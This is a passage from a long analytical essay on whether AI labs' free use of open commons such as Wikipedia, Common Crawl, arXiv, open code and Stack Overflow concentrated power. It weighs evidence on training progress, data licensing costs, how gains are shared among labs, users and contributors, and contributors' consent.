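OpenAI and GitHub both train on data from their users, so there is a loop in which users help improve the models they use. Nobody outside the labs knows how strong it is. Olmo 3.1 came close to a good commercial model of its size without training on private conversations, which suggests that user data isn't essential at that level. Anthropic also caught up with OpenAI after starting with far fewer users, which is hard to explain if the loop is decisive. User data probably helps, but the evidence doesn't show that it determines which lab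 leads.

### OpenAI's faster progress in 2026

OpenAI's figures show how models progress when the supply of public text isn't changing much. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured the loss on a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

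*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The web didn't start growing seven times as fast in February, so most of the acceleration must have come from things a rival can't download from the commons, which could include more computing power, better methods, or private and synthetic data.

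LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that came out around March in similar terms. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, a company could fall two years behind its own plans in pretraining and remain a leader because it had the money and hardware to catch up.

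The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the figures. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. A test on code is also weak evidence of how well a model predicts an encyclopedia article or a physics paper.

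The years before the acceleration may be more informative. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, so most of the improvement must have come after pretraining, the stage that uses most of the public text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

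Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

Something similar holds for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Newer models were still more capable, and they improved about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as the best open-weight models overall. Roughly half of recent progress in open-weight models therefore seems to come from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the closed labs.

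Public text still matters because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and a model trained on no text would produce no useful attempts to reward. But when every serious developer already has that text, access to it can't explain why some are ahead.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight labs

The strongest evidence that free data reduced concentration comes from China. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which makes it much cheaper to train. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × N × D rule, counting only the parameters in use. That is less than half as many as the larger developer's model in the example above. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

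A month later DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, previewed about four months earlier. Anyone could download R1's weights. American export controls had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so DeepSeek built R1 with less powerful ones. It couldn't have paid for text the way a rich American lab might have, but it could use the public web. DeepSeekMath, its earlier study, had already shown how much mathematics a developer could extract from Common Crawl.

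Other Chinese companies followed a similar path, including Alibaba with Qwen and Moonshot AI with Kimi. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. That is a small gap, but the estimate is over a year old. It also covers only released models, and labs may have better ones they haven't released.

DeepSeek is an imperfect counterexample. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and hardware. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls took effect. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in the world. Free text let these rich newcomers enter the market, but it didn't let university departments do the same.

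OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this, part of its gains came from another lab's spending, and a newcomer that relies on copying may find it hard to take the lead. Smith and colleagues note that DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training methods but didn't disclose the training data.

### If the text had never been free

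When OpenAI was starting work on GPT-3 in 2019, Google had crawled the web for two decades, scanned millions of books and designed its own AI chips. Its researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. OpenAI had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft but no search engine. If each company had needed to collect its own text, Google would have started with an enormous lead. Common Crawl removed most of that lead, much as its founder, Gil Elbaz, had hoped.

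Free data most likely reduced concentration among companies in the early years. It most helped start-ups that could raise money for chips but would have struggled to acquire a large collection of text as well. It let universities and non-profits keep doing research but didn't bring them to the frontier, because they couldn't raise the money for chips.

The critics' case is stronger if the alternative is a law that had required companies to pay for text from the beginning but let researchers use it for free. EU law already leans this way. Research organisations may mine text they can lawfully access, and rightsholders can't opt out of that as they can for commercial mining. Under such a law, commercial labs might have grown more slowly, and public projects would have had one advantage that money couldn't easily overcome. But those projects would still have needed someone to buy them computing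 power. Apertus fell well short even with a national supercomputer and as much text as a large company.

The evidence best fits the view that computing power caused capability to concentrate in a few labs, that free data permitted this, and that concentration did fall among well-funded companies. Free data could have caused the concentration only if the early users' data was decisive, which nobody has shown.

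Free data may still have shifted power from hosts and contributors to the labs, which didn't have to bargain with them. More labs would make the market less concentrated, but wouldn't give hosts or contributors a say in what the labs build. This is closer to the concern of Tarkowski and Valdelli, who describe Wikipedia as becoming part of a "dark commons" that supplies AI systems without acknowledgement. *Paradoxes of Openness*, a book chapter on scholarly infrastructure, similarly argues that openness always operates within existing structures of power.

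### Websites close to crawlers

Websites are also restricting access to text that was once free to crawl. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The restrictions were therefore most common on the pages that developers most want, such as news sites.

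Websites have good reason to block crawlers. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited by Tarkowski and Valdelli, Google crawled 2 pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, 6 in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers, so many site owners can now keep them out without knowing about robots.txt.

These measures work unevenly. A robots.txt file stops only the developers who respect it, as the Apertus team did. Labs that collected web data before 2023 can keep that data, while a company founded today finds more of the web closed. Few sites can block Google's search crawler without losing readers they need. Tarkowski and Valdelli add that closure also hurts Wikipedia, whose editors need open sources to cite and check.

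### What paid text costs

Some site owners that block crawlers sell access instead. The prices below come from press reports, mainly by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, because the companies rarely publish them.

| Text | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Google | about $60 million a year (2024) |
| News Corp newspapers | OpenAI | over $250 million in cash and credits over five years (2024) |
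| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year (2025) |
| HarperCollins books | Microsoft | $5,000 a title for three years, half of it for the author (2024) |

The Reddit contract alone costs more than 20 times as much each year as Ai2 spent on computing power for Olmo 3. It also costs seven times what Wikimedia Enterprise earned from all its customers in 2024–25. The gap between Reddit and Wikimedia reflects bargaining power rather than how useful their text is to a model.

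Text that a lab takes without permission can also cost a great deal. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, to settle a lawsuit over books it had pirated. The settlement concerned the piracy, not the training. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

A book of 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens, so $3,000 a book is 3 cents a token, and the HarperCollins price is 5 cents. At 5 cents, the 2 trillion tokens in the example would cost $100 billion. No lab is likely to pay that for one training set, and most web pages would sell for far less per token than a book. But the estimate helps explain why labs license small amounts of valuable text and look for free, private or synthetic text for the rest.

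### Whether paying would favour the incumbents

If the free web closed completely, the larger developer in the example would buy its 2 trillion tokens, while the smaller one, unable to afford any, would train on the roughly 460 billion openly licensed tokens of the Common Pile. By the Chinchilla formula, the smaller model's loss would rise from 2.02 to 2.10, widening the gap between the two models from 0.14 to 0.22. The smaller developer could offset part of this increase by repeating its text, as Comma's developers did, which the formula ignores. Even so, the gap would be wider than it is with free text, when it comes only from the difference in computing power.

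The form of the price matters as much as the amount. A flat fee costs a start-up as much as it costs Google, but Google can spread it over billions of users. Boyle argues that the copyright filters European law in effect requires of large platforms similarly protect the companies already in the market, because the filters are so expensive. Anthropic's settlement came to less than an eighth of the $13 billion it had raised that month, but a similar bill would have ended Pleias, Ai2 or almost any university project.

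Tarkowski and Warso are among the leading critics of how companies exploit open data, but they agree that scarcity would make matters worse. They observe that a shortage of good public datasets already favours companies that own data or can buy it. They recommend continuing to share as much as possible, with rules about use, rather than putting everything behind a paywall.

Exclusive contracts would be even more harmful. In the summer of 2024 Reddit tightened its robots.txt file, and for a time Google, which had already paid for access, was the only major search engine that could show recent posts from the site. Reddit said this had nothing to do with its contract with Google and that it was talking to other search engines, but Google's smaller competitors still lost access.

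Paid data might not always favour incumbents. An owner usually earns more by selling the same text to many buyers, and News Corp or Reddit would have little bargaining power if only one lab were left. Owners could also charge a share of revenue, so that a university with no revenue paid nothing and a frontier lab paid a lot. But the deals reported so far are mostly private contracts with large companies, and they don't oblige the seller to offer a newcomer the same terms.

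## How the gains are divided

Reddit and News Corp can charge for text because they can withhold it. The five commons have largely given up that power, and they received mostly gifts and fees for delivery from AI companies.

### The five commons compared

| Commons | Licence | Owner of the host | Received from AI companies | Measured change | What contributors got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
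| Wikipedia | share-alike | Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit | $8.3 million in 2024–25, from all Enterprise customers | human page views down 8% in 2025 and 11.7% in early 2026 | no money, but tools that speed up editing |
| Common Crawl | none that covers the pages | Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit | $500,000 from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 | releases down from 3–5 billion pages (2017–2023) to 2.17 billion (September 2026) | an opt-out registry |
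| arXiv | mostly its own, which grants no reuse rights | arXiv, an independent non-profit since July 2026 | sponsorship from Google and Microsoft Research | monthly submissions doubled in two years, to 40,363 (September 2026) | new theorems that anyone may use |
| Open code | permissive or copyleft | GitHub, owned by Microsoft | no known payment for the code | 3.6% more contributions per quarter among programmers who adopted AI | free Copilot or six months of Claude, for maintainers of popular projects |
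| Stack Overflow | share-alike | Stack Overflow, owned by Prosus | deals with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft at undisclosed prices | monthly questions down from about 109,000 (November 2022) to under 1,000 (September 2026) | credit when a chatbot links to an answer |

No host appears to have shared AI companies' money with its contributors. The payments also had little to do with how each commons fared. Stack Overflow signed deals with three large companies, yet new questions on the site have nearly stopped, while arXiv sells nothing and receives more papers than its moderators can comfortably handle. Stack Overflow's new questions peaked in 2014 and Wikipedia was losing readers before ChatGPT, so AI caused only part of those declines.

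Wikimedia has kept adding customers. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* also lists Mistral AI and Perplexity, again without prices. According to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026), the Foundation has also begun to slow down certain scrapers, which gives heavy users more reason to pay.

### What the labs and their investors gained

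Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in as much in a little over an hour as Wikimedia Enterprise did in all of 2024–25. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

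| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Value of the company | about $2.2 trillion, at the share price of 4 December | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors |

The adjusted figures make Anthropic's results look better because they leave out pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million. The two revenue figures also aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

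Anthropic's reported net loss is much larger and can easily mislead. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. Nolan traces most of the third-quarter loss to convertible notes, which are loans that holders can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, it owes those holders more and records the increase as a loss, so most of the reported loss was a gain for investors.

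OpenAI's losses involve more actual spending. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier.

A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth, so it can be very high before the company makes any profit. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by 4 December they had risen 45%, according to Pejic (2026) in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence because it is a target that OpenAI had already reduced, and Forlini reports that the company was struggling to raise even $20 billion.

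Early investors don't have to wait for profits, though. Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026) reports that Menlo and Lightspeed, both venture capital firms, each held about $25 billion of stock at the listing price, and that early staff sold another $25 billion. A Menlo partner said the firm's job was to return money to foundations and endowments, so some of the gain reaches charitable institutions. If the profits never come, whoever holds the shares by then will bear the loss.

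Suppliers also take a large part of the labs' revenue. Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on computing power in the third quarter, or one dollar for every $1.72 it earned. Neither revenue nor market value measures what the labs gained from the commons, since both also depend on chips, research and private data.

### What users gained

Users' gains are harder to see because most people pay little or nothing. Economists measure them as consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. Their article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the four largest providers' US revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion. Collis concluded that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

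Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe a newer survey of about 1,900 American users. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated the share of users who would refuse each amount. The area under that curve, up to $500, gives the average compensation a user would need, and

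yearly surplus = average monthly compensation × number of users × 12.

In March 2026, users valued generative AI at an estimated average of $124.50 a month. Across 115.3 million users, that came to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The average user's valuation fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

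Users value AI very unevenly. Half would have given it up for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it as the median user does, the yearly total would be $16 billion. The published mean and median imply that roughly two thirds of the average comes from compensation above $100, which fewer than a third of users would require. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority, and 12% of people refused even $500, so the upper limit of their valuations is unknown.

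The question was also hypothetical. People may answer differently when they actually have to give up ChatGPT for a month, and those who take paid online surveys may be keener on technology than other users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both problems but point out that the biases should be similar in each survey, which makes the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level.

Another problem is that the survey measures what AI is worth given today's alternatives, so measured surplus can rise when a commons declines, even if users are no better off than before. In 2020, a programmer without a chatbot could ask a question on Stack Overflow and expect an answer. Today that programmer might demand more compensation to give up a chatbot, partly because few people are left on the site to answer.

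Competition between users can also inflate the figure. Someone who gives up AI alone may fall behind colleagues who keep it, which is why some of the mathematicians surveyed this autumn pay for tools they don't enjoy using. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) argue in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that providers have users "over a barrel" because workers can't easily opt out and remain competitive. If everyone gave up AI together, each person might need less compensation.

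Other omissions make the survey understate the benefits. People may not have thought of AI built into search engines or customer service when they answered, and the survey doesn't measure what others gain when someone uses AI to prove a theorem or fix a bug.

The comparison with revenue is already out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set their $172 billion against worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion for 2025, a figure based on a July 2025 forecast. OpenAI alone took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and the two labs together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that money comes from businesses and doesn't belong in a comparison limited to consumers, but the labs' share of the gains has probably grown since 2024.

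Investors also subsidize users. OpenAI's adjusted costs last quarter were more than twice its revenue, so users were getting some of their service below cost. Prices could rise when investors want a profit. Competition makes large increases less likely, since the survey found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which its customers kept.

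### Who is left out

These estimates cover only the United States, where 56% of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2025. Among users, valuations varied most with frequency of use. The median for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users, while income made little difference. This is mildly reassuring about inequality among Americans who already use AI, but it doesn't apply to those who don't.

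Outside the United States, the gains depend more on language. Common Crawl leans heavily towards English, so models have much less text to learn from in most other languages. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and labs charge developers by the token. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap, but a developer building a service in a poorly supported language may still pay more and get worse answers.

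Many people can't use frontier AI products, or can use only the weaker versions. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although Common Crawl contains a lot of text by Russian and Chinese authors. The best version of ChatGPT costs $200 a month, and the free version has usage limits. Open-weight models avoid the subscription and the country restrictions, but someone still has to pay for the hardware to run them.

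People who contributed a lot can still be left out of the gains. A volunteer who spent years writing articles for a small-language Wikipedia may have supplied a noticeable share of the good text in that language, yet may now have a chatbot that handles the language badly.

### Why nobody can read off a source's share

Suppose a lab has three sources of text, A, B and C. Any two are enough to build a model worth 90, and one alone is worth nothing. If the lab loses A, it can still build the model from B and C, so removing A doesn't reduce the model's value. The same is true of B and of C. If the lab paid each source the value lost by removing it alone, it would pay them nothing, even though it couldn't build the model without them.

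The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint product in 1953. Imagine the sources arriving one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds on arrival:

Shapley value = average value added on arrival, over every possible order.

Three sources can arrive in six orders. The first adds nothing, the second completes a pair and adds 90, and the third adds nothing. Each source comes second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 90 × 2 ÷ 6, or 30. The three shares add up to 90.

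Small changes to the example show how little the two measures have to do with each other.

| Situation | Cost of removing A | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three sources are enough | 0 | 30 |
| All three sources are needed | 90 | 30 |
| Any two are enough, and another site copies A in full | 0 | 15 |
| Any two are enough, but the model also needs chips | 0 | 15 |

When all three sources are needed, paying each one its removal cost would take 270, three times what the model is worth. If a second site holds the same text as A, A and its copy share 30 between them, while B and C still get 30 each. Open licences encourage such copying, so a commons's calculated share may shrink as its text spreads more widely. If chips are also counted as a contributor, they get 45, because every model needs them, and each source gets 15.

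The example also shows why a single host has little bargaining power. Wikipedia could refuse to deal with a lab, but the lab would still have Common Crawl's copies and thousands of pages that paraphrase Wikipedia. But if A and B withdrew together, the lab would lose all 90. News publishers had a similar reason to act through their trade bodies.

### Removal tests and attribution tools

Developers usually measure a source's value by training one model with it and another without it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one kind of text at a time. Performance fell most when they left out web pages or books. Such a test measures how much worse a lab's model would be without a source, given everything else the lab has. A small drop doesn't mean that the model learned little from the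 source, because it may have learned the same things from other text too.

How much a source helps a model depends on the other text in the training mixture. In DeepSeek's experiments, arXiv papers slightly helped one small model but not a larger one that had already trained on code. In a small-scale test, the developers of the Common Pile lost little performance by leaving out most of the ordinary web. A lab that kept the web and left out the openly licensed text might also lose little, so the test doesn't show that the web is nearly worthless.

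Calculating Shapley values exactly would require training a model on every combination of sources. This is feasible with small models for five commons, which have 31 combinations, but the 30 sources in the Common Pile have more than a billion. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Jiachen Wang and colleagues avoided the retraining by estimating what each piece of text contributed at every step of a single run. When they tried this on a small model trained on the Pile, general web pages contributed a lot to predicting mathematical text at the beginning and very little later. The estimates apply to one training run and one kind of test, so a lab that wanted to base payments on them would first have to decide which abilities count and what each is worth in dollars.

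Other attribution tools start from a model's answer and search the training data for its sources. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between an Olmo model's answer and the model's training data within seconds. These matches are useful for checking an answer, but they don't prove that the model needed a matching page to write the sentence.

A more ambitious method estimates how an answer would change if a particular passage had counted for slightly more or less in training. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (2024), by Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google, applies this method to an 8-billion-parameter model and a collection of more than 160 billion tokens. The passages that most influenced an answer often did not state the fact in it, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. The two sets of passages overlapped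 more as models grew and trained on more text. While they differ, a payment scheme has to choose between paying for the page that states a fact and paying for the pages that helped the model produce it, and these may have different authors.

Outsiders can't apply any of these tools properly to a frontier model without its training data. Better disclosure would fix that, but it would still leave several reasonable ways to divide credit among sources that can replace one another. The choice among these methods depends partly on what the payments are for.

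### Did the labs take the value, or did the public get it back?

Khattar and Kostakis argue that volunteers supply raw material and legitimacy while AI companies keep the margins, and that "no value flows back from models to the commons". Feldman and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which creators provide their work for free, customers pay for metered access, and the revenue goes to the owners as profit or reinvestment.

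This account describes the hosts' position fairly well. The payments in the first table are tiny compared with the labs' revenue, and Stack Overflow's collapse is a real loss. But "no value" is too strong, because AI has found genuine bugs in curl and proved theorems that anyone may use. The account also omits users, three quarters of whom had no paid subscription in the March survey. And it tends to treat revenue as profit, though OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it takes in.

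Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the best case that the public got the value back. They cite the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the 20th century. If AI follows that pattern, today's valuations could be enormous and still represent a small part of the total benefit. Even if the survey has large errors, users have probably gained many times more than the labs have paid to the commons.

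This account does not distinguish between members of the public who contributed a lot and those who contributed nothing. It also omits the hosts, and free chatbot answers do nothing to cover their costs. The gains also depend on the labs continuing to offer cheap or free access, whereas anyone can keep a copy of Wikipedia.

Many contributors are also users, and some have surely gained more from AI than they lost. But they would have received this gain without contributing anything, so it isn't payment for their work. Someone who wrote a thousand answers on Stack Overflow and someone who wrote none pay the same price for a subscription, and whichever of them uses it more gains more. The offers to open-source maintainers are an exception. Anthropic's is worth $1,200, and people qualified for it through their contributions.

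## Whether contributors' intentions carry moral weight

Most contributors to the commons never asked for payment, so the lack of payment doesn't show that the labs wronged them. Some critics think the labs still wronged them, because contributors meant to help the public and not a handful of companies. Assessing this claim requires knowing what contributors intended, and why their intentions should bind anyone else once the work is public.

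### What contributors wanted

In 2007 the information scientist Oded Nov published a survey of 151 English Wikipedia editors. They rated fun as their strongest motive, followed by ideology, which included the belief that information should be free. Editors who had more fun also edited more, but those who cared more about ideology didn't.

Programmers' motives are at least as mixed. In 2005 Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf reported on a survey of 684 open-source contributors. Many enjoyed the work, but about 40% were also earning money from it. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021) surveyed 242 contributors about why they had started and why they continued. Experienced contributors had often become more altruistic, and newcomers more interested in careers, learning and fun. Even one person may therefore not have a single intention throughout ten years of work.

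A contributor's motive also doesn't determine what they would think of AI training. An editor who wrote for fun has already enjoyed the writing, whether or not a model is later trained on it. An editor who believes information should be free might welcome a chatbot that explains things to millions of people, or resent a company that charges for it.

Surveys directly about training are small, and their results depend heavily on who takes part. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed work, and nobody wanted to opt out. But BigCode found participants through research organisations and events such as the Mozilla Festival, which attract people who already like open data.

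By the time BigCode trained its StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out. Some wanted to be asked first, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying. Others feared legal trouble if a model reproduced their work, or gave the non-moral reason that their code was too bad to learn from.

In *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 32 software practitioners, including six who had asked BigCode to remove their code. Those six stressed that developers should get permission before using code. Participants said unethical sourcing could lead to programmers being exploited, but most tended to overlook labour rights when they defined ethical sourcing. Most participants would accept an accuracy loss of no more than 10% for an ethically sourced model.

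Some maintainers have turned their objections into rules. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) quotes the maintainer of Shoelace, a library of web components, who asks people not to contribute AI-generated code, partly because of doubts about the ethics of the code the AI learned from.

Volunteers who know from the start that they are training an AI can be glad to do it. OpenAssistant recruited people to write and rate conversations for an open chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that over 95% of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey were glad they had contributed. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably missed people who had lost interest. The volunteers also knew that anyone could use the result, so it isn't clear whether they were glad because they had agreed in advance or because the project was open.

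Wikipedia's editors disagree about AI, and some have mixed views themselves. The Wikipedian's *Paris Syndrome* describes an editor, Chaotic Enby, who founded one group to remove AI-generated text from Wikipedia and another to help editors use AI tools. In haykranen.nl's *I had an AI identity crisis at a hackathon*, a Wikimedian describes volunteers' mixed feelings when colleagues proudly showed off software they had made with AI. The models used to make it had learned from Wikimedians who were neither paid nor credited.

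This evidence rules out both the claim that contributors as a group oppose training and the claim that they don't mind it. Many can't have had any view when they contributed, because nobody had yet built a useful chatbot.

### The Flickr photographs

Photographers had this argument several years before writers and programmers did. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, let its users publish under Creative Commons licences, and by 2014 they had published almost 400 million photos this way. That June its owner, Yahoo, released about a quarter of them as a dataset for machine vision research. *YFCC100M* (2015) reports that the dataset contains roughly 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), the photos came from 578,268 users, an average of about 170 each.

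Other groups then built smaller datasets from Yahoo's. *AI_Commons* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023) traces the history of MegaFace, a set of 3 million photos that became standard for training and testing face recognition. Developers used such datasets in hundreds of projects, including surveillance and military ones.

In January 2019 IBM released a collection of nearly a million Flickr photos, with descriptions of the people in them, to try to reduce bias in face recognition. Some of the photographers were surprised and upset when NBC News told them. Georg Holzer had chosen an open licence so that nonprofits and artists could use his photos, according to the NBC story quoted in *Facial recognition’s ‘dirty little secret’* (2019). Greg Peverill-Conti, who had more than 700 photos in the collection, told NBC that none of the people in them knew their images were being used this way. ITPro's *IBM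 used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent* adds that IBM offered to remove people who asked. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports IBM's defence that the project was for research and not for sale.

The people pictured in face recognition datasets had the strongest complaint, because they had licensed nothing and faced a loss of privacy. Some photographers could also complain that dataset builders had broken their licences. The researcher Adam Harvey found datasets that left out the required credit or ignored a ban on commercial use. But someone who had photographed mountains, and whose licence the builders had followed, could object only that they hadn't shared their photos for AI training. Most contributors of text and code are in a similar position to the mountain photographer, so the objections to face recognition datasets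 apply only partly to them.

Tarkowski and Warso think hardly anyone in the early 2000s could have predicted this use. That excuses the photographers who chose the licence then, but not Yahoo, which knew in 2014 what the dataset was for. A lab that crawls millions of websites can reasonably say that asking everyone is impractical, but Yahoo ran the site and could have sent every photographer a message.

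### Consent to uses nobody foresaw

The simplest defence of the labs is that contributors agreed to let others reuse their work. Open licences exist so that strangers don't have to ask permission, and nobody can list every future use. If the licences covered only the uses that contributors had foreseen, they would also exclude uses contributors like. For example, few people who edited Wikipedia in 2001 would have foreseen a smartphone app that reads articles aloud.

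This defence doesn't cover most of Common Crawl or arXiv, because most of their text has no open licence. Even for openly licensed work, one can doubt that people consent to something they couldn't have imagined. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with biobanks, which store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet. Many countries allow broad consent, in which a donor agrees to a range of future research, but it usually comes with safeguards that open licences lack. For example, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, adopted in its current form in 2016, requires an ethics committee to approve the use of stored samples. It also requires that donors be told about possible commercial use and be allowed to withdraw.

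In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, believing it was for a study of diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and some of this work contradicted the tribe's account of its history. In 2010 the university paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the blood. The form's wording arguably covered some of the later research, but what the donors understood it to mean still mattered.

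Defenders of the labs can reply that blood is a poor comparison, because it contains private facts about the donor and the donor's relatives, while an encyclopedia article is public from its first day. Wikipedia's licence has also always let anyone sell copies, so contributors could foresee commercial use. But they didn't foresee a product that could replace the site it was trained on, usually without citing it.

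The reply succeeds against the charge that the labs took openly licensed text without permission. But someone who has permission to take something may still owe something in return. A person who lends a friend a car may still expect the friend to refill the tank. Khattar and Kostakis call mass scraping "legally fine, but not ethically", and complain that contributors can't allow public uses while refusing corporate ones. They are right that the licence doesn't offer this choice, but it never did, and people who wanted it could have published work on their own sites under a non-commercial licence.

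The argument from surprise also gets weaker each year. Anyone who started contributing after ChatGPT's launch could have known that labs would probably train on the work. Long-standing contributors who kept going may have accepted this, or disliked it but cared too much about the project to leave.

### The norms under which people shared

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge unforeseen uses of information without asking what each person imagined. Under her 2004 theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even though the information is the same.

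The theory explains the Flickr case well. Someone who lets a friend post a party photo of them expects people to look at it. A company that measures their face to train a recognition system is a different kind of recipient with a different purpose.

Nissenbaum's theory fits Wikipedia less easily. She was writing about privacy, and most articles contain no secrets. Wikipedia's norms also allow anyone to use its content, including companies. A critic could add that the theory is biased towards old habits, since any new technology will break some of them. Nissenbaum anticipated this objection. She favours existing norms by default, but accepts that a new practice can override them if it better serves the purposes of the setting.

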